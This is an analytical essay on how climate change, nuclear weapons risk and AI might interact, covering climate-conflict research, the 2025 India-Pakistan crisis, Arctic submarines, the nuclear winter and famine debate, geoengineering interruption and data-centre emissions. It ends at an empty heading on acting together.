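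Hsiang and his co-authors measured changes in heat and rainfall in standard deviations, which show how much a place's climate normally varies. A year at least one standard deviation hotter than average comes about once in six years. For each standard deviation of extra heat or more extreme rainfall, the median estimate was 14 percent more conflict between groups and 4 percent more violence between individuals. For conflict between groups, half of the estimated distribution lay between 6 and 14 percent, and a tenth lay below zero.

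People often misquote the 14 percent figure. *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025), an otherwise careful review, gives it as the effect of one degree Celsius rather than one standard deviation. In much of the tropics, the standard deviation of average temperature from year to year is well under one degree.

The estimate has also fallen. In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2025), Burke, Ferguson, Hsiang and Miguel update the 2013 analysis and report a median of about 5 percent from 47 studies of conflict between groups. They describe the newer effects as roughly half the size of the earlier ones. Estimates often shrink as a field grows because striking results tend to appear first, although the researchers tested for such a bias in 2013 and found no strong sign of it.

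If a country has a 10 percent chance of civil conflict in an ordinary year, the newer estimate implies a 10.5 percent chance in a hot year. Hsiang and colleagues expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. That would mean about 10 to 20 percent more conflict if people reacted to permanent warming as they do to one hot year. People might adapt and react less, but Burke and colleagues doubt it, because studies that cover longer periods and allow for delayed effects tend to find larger effects.

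Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to settle disputes in the field by questioning 11 leading researchers, including some who had publicly disagreed with one another. Each researcher was interviewed for six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. They estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century and, on average, that it had substantially raised the risk in 5 percent of conflicts. They put the probability that climate change would substantially raise the risk at 13 percent if the world warmed by about 2°C and 26 percent at about 4°C, assuming societies otherwise stayed as they are.

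These are judgements, and the experts' estimates for the hotter future varied widely, from 10 to 50 percent. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, adds that the study does not clearly separate climate from climate change. Droughts affected wars long before human-caused warming, so even if climate influenced 10 percent of the risk, that warming accounts for only part of it.

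A study published in May 2026 has the same limitation. Tyler Bagwell, a statistician at Rice University, and his colleagues mapped where 555 armed conflicts began between 1950 and 2023, by Table.Media's count, and compared them with two natural cycles in ocean temperature. The risk of conflict was higher during El Niño, the warm phase of the Pacific cycle, than during its cool phase. According to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*, this link held mainly in regions that El Niño makes drier, and the researchers found no credible link where it brings more rain. The risk also seemed to rise only after drought passed a threshold. If so, an average effect per standard deviation will overstate the harm from mild warming and may understate the harm from severe warming.

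### Objections to the statistics

In 2018 Courtland Adams, Tobias Ide, Jon Barnett and Adrien Detges argued that researchers had mostly studied places that were already violent or easy to research, and so had overstated the link between climate and conflict. According to New Security Beat, Hsiang objected that they had insinuated "some kind of bias boogeyman" without showing that anyone had made an error or how such bias would change the findings.

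A later paper, *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, checked the charge with a broader measure of scholarly attention. It found weaker evidence that researchers favour violent countries, but even stronger evidence that they favour convenient ones, such as former British colonies. Choosing violent countries cannot create a false link between heat and violence in a study that compares each country with itself, because a country that is always violent is as violent in cool years as in hot ones unless heat affects the violence. But it does make the results risky to apply to peaceful countries that nobody has studied.

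Climate also seems to be a weak cause of conflict compared with others. Mach's experts ranked it low on a list of 16 influences, well below poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. Justin Mankin, a co-author of the El Niño study, agrees that social and political factors are far stronger. He told Inside Climate News that treating climate impacts as a security problem "invites militarized responses" (*Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*).

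Hsiang and colleagues think such rankings compare unlike things. The number of police on New York's streets affects daily crime there, even though population much better explains why New York has more crime than North Dakota. Similarly, poverty may explain where wars happen while the weather helps explain when. They are right that a weak predictor can still be a real cause, but Mach and her co-authors say it is uncertain how much climate changes the timing of conflicts and how much it adds to their number. A drought that brings a war forward by a year does much less harm than one that starts a war that would not otherwise have happened.

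The best support for the threat multiplier comes from studies of where heat and drought affect violence most. Koubi cites research in which one extra degree raised the likelihood of conflict by 54 percent in areas where farmers and herders live side by side, but by 17 percent elsewhere. Burke and colleagues found that heat had a far smaller effect on conflict in richer African countries. In Mexico, the effect of heat on homicide fell after the government expanded cash payments to poor families. In Indonesia, low rainfall led to conflict except where local irrigation was good.

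So warming does interact with poverty, as the phrase "threat multiplier" suggests. The same result makes the idea less relevant to most nuclear-armed states, which are richer than the countries in these studies and better able to feed their people in a drought.

### From civil conflict to war between states

Mach's experts excluded wars between states because those wars have different causes. Nina von Uexkull and Halvard Buhaug's brief for the European Union, *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (Joint Research Centre, 2026), concludes with medium confidence that climate matters more for local, low-intensity violence than for major civil wars or wars between states. It assigns only low confidence, meaning limited evidence or little agreement, to the concern that warming might lead states to fight over rivers or Arctic resources. Von Uexkull and Buhaug were both among Mach's 11 experts,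 so their brief is not an independent second opinion, though it includes newer research.

The world had 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most on record, and 2024 was also the hottest year on record. Von Uexkull and Buhaug warn against drawing much from this. A rise in both conflict and temperature does not show that one caused the other.

Civil conflicts can still matter here if they draw in nuclear powers. In Holz's route to nuclear war, ruined farmland causes mass migration, which destabilizes states and leads to war. The brief finds limited evidence that migration leads to conflict, except in herding regions such as the Sahel, south of the Sahara. It also finds little evidence that drought or displacement was important to Syria's uprising, although events there appear to match Holz's route. The region had its worst drought on record, many farming families moved to the cities,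 a civil war followed in 2011, and American and Russian forces later intervened on different sides. But the protesters' demands were mainly political, and the government's brutal response turned their protests into a war.

By a rough estimate using Kempkey and colleagues' step-by-step formula, if warming made smaller conflicts 10 percent more common and nothing else changed, the risk of a great-power war starting from one of them would also rise by 10 percent. The true increase is probably smaller, because the conflicts most sensitive to climate are clashes between villages or herders, which great powers rarely join.

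### India and Pakistan in 2025

India and Pakistan are the nuclear powers most likely to fight a war in which warming plays a part. Both have large rural populations, they dispute Kashmir, and they share the Indus and its tributaries, which supply most of Pakistan's irrigation water. In March 2025, Koubi listed the Indus among the basins where climate shifts and unilateral dam building raise tensions.

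On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, which gives India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. Pakistan replied that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war.

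On 7 May, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it said were terrorist bases. The two countries then attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery, and by 10 May they were hitting each other's air bases. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had taken place. A ceasefire began the same day.

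False information spread quickly. Indian television channels falsely reported that the navy had attacked the port of Karachi. A fake video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. The most dangerous rumour was that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak. Neither government is known to have acted on any of these stories, but the Kirana Hills rumour might have mattered a great deal if the fighting had continued.

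Warming does not appear to have played a role in any of this. Terrorism triggered the crisis, and no weather event was involved. India suspended the treaty to punish Pakistan, not because it was short of water. India had also sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir after an attack in 2016 and bombed Pakistan after another in 2019, both times while the treaty was in force. If the climate had been stable since 1960, the events of May 2025 would very probably have been much the same.

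Climate policy played a small part in the dispute over the treaty. India had asked to renegotiate it before the attack, and its reasons included population growth and the need for more clean energy, which for India means dams on the western rivers. That need comes from trying to limit warming, not from warming itself. Von Uexkull and Buhaug note that such responses can also affect peace, but that the risks are poorly understood.

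The history of shared rivers is fairly reassuring. Vision of Humanity cites the Ecological Threat Report, which finds that states have fought no war over water in the modern era, and Koubi notes that countries often find ways to cooperate over it. The Indus treaty survived wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. India has too little reservoir space on the western rivers to hold back their flow for long, but it can alter the timing of the flow, which can hurt farmers at planting time.

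But part of that record depended on treaties. The Indus treaty has no clause that lets one side suspend it, but after the ceasefire India's home minister said his country would never restore it. When heavy monsoon rains caused floods in August 2025, India warned Pakistan through its embassy instead of the treaty's joint commission, and Pakistan's planning minister still accused India of "water aggression". Nothing worse followed, but warming could make a future crisis worse. It will bring more floods and droughts, and either can look like an attack if the treaty is not working.

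### The Arctic

The argument that Arctic warming is linked to nuclear danger rests on military geography. RUSI's *A Warning About Warming* explains that early-warning radars have stood in the far north since the 1950s because the shortest route for missiles between the United States and Russia crosses the North Pole. Northern Russia also has the world's largest concentration of civilian and military nuclear installations, according to the European Leadership Network's *The nuclearisation of the Russian Arctic* (2020).

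Gryazin and Marinova (2026) argue in *Climate change exacerbates nuclear risks in the Arctic* that warming is physically changing the conditions in which nuclear deterrence operates in the region. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's (2026) summary of the article, Russia's missile submarines rely heavily on sea ice to hide, so less ice makes them more visible. It also leads to more encounters between rival forces, and both changes could cause a miscalculation.

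Reliable satellite measurements show that the area of Arctic sea ice that survives to the end of summer has shrunk by about 12 percent per decade since 1979. Russia has twelve ballistic missile submarines with up to 192 missiles between them, and its nuclear submarines have become much more active in northern waters over the past decade, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

It is plausible that less ice makes submarines easier to find, but this is much less certain than the facts it connects. Ice keeps ships and aircraft away from a submarine, and the grinding of the floes covers its noise. But the Arctic Ocean still freezes over every winter. Russia can also keep its submarines in open water near its coast, where its ships and aircraft can protect them. The submarines' missiles can reach the United States from there. Navies keep their detection records secret, so outsiders cannot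 check whether submarines have become easier to find. If they have, better sensors and AI may be a bigger cause than the melting, although open water would make it easier to install those sensors.

Warming could increase Russian leaders' fear of losing their submarines, even if the submarines were safe. As with tracking by AI, that fear could tempt them to use the submarines early.

Politics has changed the Arctic faster than the climate has. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Finland and Sweden to join NATO, which greatly lengthened the alliance's northern border with Russia. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The looming missile crisis in the Arctic* (2025) warns that new American missiles in northern Finland or Norway could leave Russia no time to retaliate with submarines that are in port. This danger would exist even without global warming.

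Warming gives governments more reason to be in the Arctic. Russia expects to profit from Arctic trade as the ice melts and is increasing its military presence in the region, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Crown Jewel in Peril* (2026). More ships and exercises mean more chances for an accident. The 2019 explosion at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, is a poor example of this risk, though the Woodwell Climate Research Center's *Global Risk and Security Arctic Case Study* (2023) cites it as one. The explosion had nothing to do with melting ice. It killed five Russian specialists during a weapons test at a range the navy has used since the 1950s.

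Gryazin and Marinova also worry that thawing ground could release radioactive waste from Soviet test sites. That would harm people and wildlife, but it is hard to see how it would start a war.

Gryazin and Marinova make a stronger case about institutions. The Arctic Council, where the region's governments discuss common problems, excludes military security from its work, and arms control talks do not cover the regional climate. The war in Ukraine has also paralysed the Council, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Rethinking Arctic governance* (2026). Gryazin and Marinova propose talks among scientists, diplomats and defence officials, and new agreements on incidents at sea. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement in 1972 to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing one another. A working version would make encounters safer regardless of how much ice there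 was.

### Damaged bases and new reactors

Warming can also damage nuclear sites directly. In March 2019 a flood covered about a third of Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Russian Climate Opportunism* (2026) reports that thawing ground threatens buildings and energy supplies in Russia. *The global responsibility to prepare for intersecting climate and nuclear risks* lists damage to nuclear facilities among the main ways climate change could raise nuclear risk.

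Such damage mainly endangers the people nearby. It would make war more likely only if it knocked out a warning system or cut leaders off from their forces during a crisis. American nuclear command kept working through the Offutt flood. Militaries design these systems to survive a nuclear attack, so most should survive a flood, though older systems in poorer countries may be less robust.

The only link from climate to nuclear weapons that the Bulletin's board mentioned in January is that the spread of nuclear power for clean electricity could help some countries make bombs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Posture in 2025 and Beyond* reports that 59 reactors were under construction worldwide in mid-2024. Russia was supplying 26 of them, including at least 20 abroad, for customers such as Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey, as well as India and China, which already have nuclear weapons.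 In Europe, Kustova and Quintana Cabrera (2026) find much stronger political support for nuclear power but doubt that a lasting revival will follow without changes to regulation and finance.

An ordinary power reactor is also poorly suited to making a bomb. The dispute with Iran is about its plants for enriching uranium, not the Russian-built power station at Bushehr. The proliferation risk comes mostly from countries that insist on making their own fuel, and many of them want reactors for reasons other than climate, such as reducing their dependence on imported gas. But more reactors mean more places where an attack could spread radiation, a greater concern now that the norm against such attacks is eroding.

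### Where weaker norms matter

Civil conflict depends mostly on income and government, so weaker international norms do not change the link researchers have measured between heat and civil conflict. Weaker norms have more effect on the links between warming and war that nobody has measured.

| Link | Measured | Plausible but not measured | Would weaker norms make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and drought lead to civil conflict | About 5% more conflict per standard deviation of heat | Much larger effects beyond a threshold | Only slightly |
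| States fight over shared rivers | No modern war over water | A flood or drought that looks like an attack | Yes, if water treaties lapse |
| Melting ice exposes submarines | The loss of ice | Submarines that are easier to find | No |
| Rival forces meet more often in the Arctic | More submarine activity | A collision or accident that escalates | Yes, if rules for encounters lapse |
| Weather damages nuclear sites | Floods and thawing ground | Loss of warning or command in a crisis | No |
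| Nuclear power spreads | Reactors under construction | A civilian programme that leads to a bomb | Yes, if inspections weaken |

Water treaties, inspections and rules for ships all help governments tell an accident from a hostile act. Without them, the same flood or encounter at sea is more dangerous. Warming and weaker norms therefore interact, but the effect may be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that crises between India and Pakistan account for a quarter of the world's risk of nuclear war. If warming made those crises 15 percent more frequent, the total risk would rise by just under 4 percent. If weaker norms made each crisis 20 percent more likely to turn nuclear, the total would rise by 5 percent. Both together would raise it by 9.5 percent, less than one percentage point more than the sum of the separate increases.

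Even the 15 percent is generous, because it applies an effect from civil conflict to a rivalry in which terrorism has set off the recent crises. A very severe drought could still raise the risk by more than any average suggests, particularly if it came while the Indus treaty was suspended. Governments have never faced warming of 3 or 4°C, and von Uexkull and Buhaug caution that past research may become a poor guide in a much hotter world. That makes the risk later this century uncertain, but it isn't evidence that warming has already made nuclear war more likely.

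## How each threat could worsen the damage done by the others

Warming has probably added little to the chance of nuclear war so far, but it could affect how many people such a war would kill. **Severity** is the harm a disaster does if it happens, and expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. If a condition made war 10 percent more likely and 10 percent deadlier, expected deaths would rise by 21 percent.

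The severity of a nuclear war depends largely on whether survivors have enough food. In one widely cited set of estimates, the explosions in a war between the United States and Russia would kill 360 million people, about 5 percent of humanity. A common threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 percent, so hunger would have to kill about as many people again for the war to reach it. How many would starve depends on how much soot burning cities send into the upper atmosphere, which scientists sharply dispute. There has been far less research on whether a warmer climate would make the hunger worse. It probably would in a smaller war, because warming strains the food reserves and trade that people would need to survive.

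### From burning cities to failed harvests

**Nuclear winter** is the global cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. The theory dates from the early 1980s and has five steps:

1. **Fires.** The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises as if up a chimney and draws in fresh air from all sides.
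2. **Soot.** The fires turn part of the fuel into black carbon. The amount depends on what burns and how completely.
3. **Rise.** Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 12 kilometres up, is above the weather, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the black particles, and the warmed air carries them higher still.
4. **Cooling.** The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. Land starts to cool within weeks, and temperatures are lowest two or three years after the war. Rainfall also declines.
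5. **Harvest loss.** Crops get less light and warmth and ripen late or not at all.

Forest fires provide some evidence for the third step. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, and stayed there for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot each, and researchers usually assume at least 250 times as much when they model a nuclear war. A nuclear explosion also does not always cause a firestorm, since there was one in Hiroshima in 1945 but not in Nagasaki.

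### Estimates of famine

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her co-authors combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have after each of six hypothetical nuclear wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, nuclear weapons hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of humanity without food |
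|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

On these figures, every war except the smallest would be a global catastrophe. With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and the world's main crops produce 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, crop production falls by about 90 percent and farmland cools by almost 15°C. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age.

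Xia and her co-authors estimated how many people would be without food under a set of assumptions. These estimates are not forecasts of deaths, although people often quote them that way. The assumptions are that all international food trade stops, people eat all stored food in the first year, and half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. Each country then gives a survival ration of 1,911 calories a day to as many of its people as it can, and the rest get nothing.

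In all but the largest war, including one that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock and wasted no food at home, and if countries shared the food equally. Nobody expects governments to manage this. Most of the 2.5 billion would therefore go hungry because food did not reach them, even though the world could still grow enough.

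The estimates also leave out several things that could raise or lower the death toll. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, or companies might produce food from seaweed and bacteria, but farms might also run out of fuel and fertiliser. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, cites research in which continued trade, foreign aid and very fast adaptation prevent many, possibly all, of the famine deaths. Jehn wrote this submission to a UN panel with help from ALLFED, an organisation that develops such emergency foods, so some optimism is to be expected. He admits that there are no clear ideas for how to keep trade and cooperation going after a nuclear war. Researchers also haven't calibrated their crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and the first trials in growth chambers were still under way in February.

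### The dispute about fire

The most serious challenge to these estimates comes from *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They simulated the smallest war in the table, from the fireballs to the global climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

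They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot starting at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, and this time the simulated world cooled about as much as in earlier studies. So the two sides largely agree about what soot does once it is high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) explains that they disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows a nuclear explosion.

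Alan Robock of Rutgers, a co-author of the famine estimates, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos group had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, and had run the fires for too short a time. They also objected that the group had left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which helps smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos group ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, and argued that their wind was gentle enough for a firestorm and that most of the soot that can get high enough does so early. They agreed that the effect of condensation needs more research. They also agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but they thought one unlikely in the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

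That last point may be right, though concrete buildings are full of furniture, plastics and fuel. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) simulated 100 city fires and found that their climate effect depended heavily on the amount of fuel. When 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre of city, the soot had no effect on the global climate. When 160 kilograms burned and the fires resembled past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

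Wagman and colleagues work at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, which complicates a popular explanation of the dispute. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling since the 1980s, while weapons scientists have mostly doubted it. Ross links the doubts to the laboratories' interest in keeping the threat of a first strike credible, since an attacker whose own harvests would fail has less reason to attack. This pattern is a good reason to want independent checks, particularly as Jehn reports that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, but it doesn't show how much of a city would burn. The university side also has a weakness, because a small group of researchers wrote most of its studies and many reuse the same simulations.

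Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found that uncertainty grows with every step from the explosions to their effects on society, and is relatively large for the fires and their smoke and for how people would respond. The report does not say which side is right. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not match particular wars to particular outcomes. It recommended that several groups simulate the same wars with different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

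The committee also thought that some earlier studies assumed wars that were too big. Some had both sides fire their entire arsenals, whereas firing about half is more likely. The largest of the committee's four baseline wars involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia's largest case. Her figure of more than 5 billion people without food therefore applies to something close to the worst war possible with today's arsenals.

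A large nuclear war could still be catastrophic even if the sceptics were mostly right about fires. Suppose only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. That would be 15 million tonnes, close to Xia's second case, in which more than 900 million people have no food. The Los Alamos results cast much more doubt on a global famine after a small war in South Asia than after a large one between the United States and Russia.

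CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Brian Toon, notes that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth. Toon co-wrote the 1983 paper that named nuclear winter and also worked on Xia's estimates, and he too describes deaths from the environmental effects as difficult to predict. A UN scientific panel will report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

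### Why warming would not cancel a nuclear winter

The smallest war in Xia's table cools farmland by up to 1.5°C, roughly as much as greenhouse gases have warmed the planet. That warming might help a little in cold farming regions, where an extra degree can decide whether wheat ripens before the frost, but the similar size of the two changes does not mean they would cancel out. Farmers and builders are also slow to adapt to warming, so many fields and pipes still suit a colder climate. Jehn suggested in 2023 that this lag might reduce the harm from cooling, but stressed that the idea was speculative.

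Warming would offset a smaller share of the cooling in a larger war. With 2°C of warming and 15°C of cooling, farmland would still be 13°C colder than before the warming. Nor would warming restore the sunlight that crops need to grow. In the largest war Xia modelled, the sunlight reaching farmland falls by up to 130 watts per square metre. Soot in the stratosphere also destroys ozone, which lets more ultraviolet radiation through once the sky clears.

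The smallest war would cool the world within two years by about as much as greenhouse gases have warmed it in more than a century. Farmers choose crops that suit their local climate, and a nuclear winter would put most of those crops outside their normal range. The National Academies warn against predicting the effects of cooling by reversing the results of warming studies, because slow change gives people and ecosystems time to adapt and sudden cooling does not. A country that had spent decades preparing for heat, with new crop varieties and shallower water pipes, might suffer more than one that had not. Most of the soot would be gone after about ten years, but the carbon dioxide would still be there.

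The clearest way warming could worsen the damage from a nuclear war is by reducing food reserves. Jehn estimates that the world stores about three-quarters of a year's supply of food. In the smallest war, losing 7 percent of crops for five years would add up to 35 percent of one year's harvest, or about four months of food. If governments shared their reserves, they could cover this loss and have food left over. But if droughts just before the war had cut reserves to three months (an invented figure), the same war would exhaust them in the fourth year and cause a general shortage. Reserves would make less difference in a larger war, because losing half of all crops would use up even full stores in the second year.

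Geography makes this compound damage worse. Warming harms harvests most in the tropics, while nuclear winter harms them most in the north. In an ordinary bad year, African and Middle Eastern countries can buy grain from exporters such as Russia and the United States. After a nuclear war, those exporters would have some of the largest crop losses. In Xia's third case, with 27 million tonnes of soot, the northern nuclear powers lose 30 to 86 percent of the calories from their main crops and fish, while India, Pakistan and Israel lose less than 10 percent.

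Weak norms could also worsen food shortages after a nuclear war. When rice prices soared in 2007 and 2008, several exporters stopped selling abroad to protect their own consumers, which pushed prices up further, even though nothing had destroyed the world's harvest. After a nuclear war, governments would have far more reason to keep their grain, and the norm that they should continue exporting it has never been strong.

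Trade in other goods could fail as well. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, published in October 2026, Nick Ritchie argues that even limited use of nuclear weapons could spread failures through food, water, energy and finance. This is plausible even without nuclear winter. ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* suggests that the greatest threat may be a combination of disasters. Neither source gives a measured effect for its claim.

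Jehn knew of only limited exploratory research on how a nuclear war would interact with an already stressed planet. Simulations have not filled this gap, because most assume the climate of around 2000. Xia and her co-authors compared each simulated war with a world in which the conditions of the year 2000 repeat. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses older simulations with the same baseline and a newer one, with updated conditions, of the smallest war.

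### If a war interrupted solar geoengineering

The most dramatic combination involves **stratospheric aerosol injection**, which means spraying reflective particles, usually sulphates, into the upper atmosphere to hide some of the warming. Nobody yet uses it on a large scale. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If governments stopped spraying, the hidden warming would return.

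In 2013, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe" that could occur if society were spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet. In their scenario, a nuclear war, a pandemic or some other disaster leaves society unable to continue the spraying. Temperatures then rise rapidly, when survivors have already lost much of their food supply and government. The three researchers thought the outcome hard to predict but included human extinction among the plausible worst cases.

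Nuclear winter would delay the warming that follows when spraying stops. Suppose that spraying hides 2°C of warming and that soot from a war then cools the world by 5°C. The sulphates would be gone within two years, but the soot's cooling would largely mask their loss. As the soot cleared over the following decade, temperatures would return to their pre-war level and then rise another 2°C. Farmers who had managed to switch to crops for the cold would have to switch again, to crops for a hotter climate than the one they had farmed in before the war. If the Los Alamos group is right and little soot reaches the stratosphere, the rebound would be smaller but would start almost at once.

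For any of this to happen, governments must start a large programme and keep it going for years while emissions stay high. The war must then stop every operator and keep anyone from restarting the flights for a long time. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that these conditions are hard to meet. The particles fall slowly, so operators would have some months to resume before temperatures rose much, and several countries could keep spare aircraft. Spraying is also cheap for a government, at an estimated cost of about $10 billion to $20 billion a year for each degree of cooling, so one surviving country might be able to take over.

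These are good objections to the idea that any interruption would be disastrous, but they are weaker if the cause is a nuclear war, which might destroy the industry of most countries able to run such a programme and leave the rest with more urgent problems. Operators who survived might help by pausing while the soot was thick and resuming gradually as it cleared. Baum and his co-authors left open whether to use geoengineering, because they held that the choice depends on whether a double catastrophe is more likely to ruin the world than unmasked warming is. They also thought their scenario strengthened the case for cutting emissions, because the rebound can only be as large as the warming that the particles hide.

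### AI's effect on emissions

AI could worsen warming through the electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. These figures cover all data-centre computing, not just AI, and the use of AI has grown greatly since. The agency put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to some 300 million by 2035.

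It also estimated that existing uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 if industries adopted them widely. That is more than four times the expected emissions, but power stations are already burning fuel for data centres, and companies may never make the changes needed to achieve the savings. Cheaper energy could also lead people to use more of it.

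AI's electricity use has a tiny direct effect on temperature. Climate scientists expect about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions of 300 million tonnes a year for 25 years would therefore warm the world by about three thousandths of a degree, and ten times as much would add only three hundredths. Data centres can cause serious local shortages of power and water, but AI's electricity use is not a significant route to global catastrophe.

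### How firm each link is

In the table below, a link is "established" if observation or agreement between rival groups supports it, "modelled" if it rests on simulations whose assumptions are open to dispute, and "speculative" if nobody has yet simulated or measured it convincingly.

| Link | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large amount of soot in the stratosphere cools the world | Established in outline | Both sides' climate models agree |
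| Burning cities would send up that much soot | Modelled, disputed | The result depends on fuel and the type of fire |
| Billions would starve after a large war | Modelled | It depends on the soot, trade and adaptation |
| Low reserves and export bans worsen a food shortage | Established for ordinary shortages | The rice crisis of 2007 and 2008 |
| Warming makes a nuclear winter deadlier | Speculative | Simulations rarely start from today's climate |
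| Temperatures rebound if spraying stops | Modelled, with little dispute | The particles fall out and the carbon dioxide stays |
| A war stops the spraying for years | Speculative | No large programme exists |
| Data centres add to emissions | Established, but small | Measured electricity use |
| AI cuts emissions by more than it adds | Modelled | It depends on wide adoption |

The evidence for the speculative link between warming and nuclear winter would be the easiest to improve. Researchers already have the climate and crop models, and could rerun the smallest war scenario with the climate of 2026 or 2050 and grain reserves as low as they would be after two bad harvests. How a modern city would burn is harder to study, because researchers can't test it with a full-scale experiment.

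## Whether the threats can be addressed separately

Premise (6), that governments must address the threats together, would not follow even if every link between the threats were well established. When several causes jointly produce a danger, weakening any one of them reduces the danger. The historical evidence also mostly supports separate action. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons while quarrelling about much else, and the arms and climate talks that failed in 2026 failed largely for different reasons. However, hostility between great powers can block several agreements at once, and some remedies for one threat make another worse.

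### The arithmetic of reducing one threat at a time

Suppose, with invented figures, that nuclear-armed rivals have two serious crises a decade and that each has a 1 percent chance of turning nuclear. The risk is then about 2 percent a decade. If warming raises the number of crises to three and hasty decisions based on AI raise the chance per crisis to 2 percent, the risk rises to about 6 percent. Warming alone would have added one percentage point and AI alone two, but together they add four because the number of crises is multiplied by the chance per crisis.

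If the rivals now agree to give their leaders more time to decide, and this halves the chance per crisis, the risk falls by three percentage points to 3 percent, even though nobody has done anything about warming. Without the effects of warming and AI, the agreement would have reduced the risk by only one point. Compounding therefore makes a separate agreement more valuable, as long as it works equally well in the more dangerous world.

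Halving one factor halves only the part of the total risk that depends on it. If false alarms in calm times add 2 percent to the 6 percent from crises, halving the number of crises lowers the total from 8 to 5 percent. No single agreement is likely to be enough, but several can each reduce the risk somewhat, even before the others are in place.

This reasoning fails if the same condition blocks every agreement. Suppose treaties on missiles, AI and emissions each have a 40 percent chance of being agreed when the great powers are on good terms and no chance when they are not. While relations are bad, separate negotiations will achieve nothing, and improving relations is the only useful diplomacy. Governments can still act alone by checking their own warning systems or building up grain reserves.

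Addressing the threats separately also fails if a remedy for one worsens another enough to outweigh its benefit. India's planned dams on the western Indus rivers would reduce emissions but alarm Pakistan, and reactors that replace coal can spread nuclear skills. Climate and weapons officials need to consult each other about such cases, but they do not need a joint treaty to do so.

### The case for acting together

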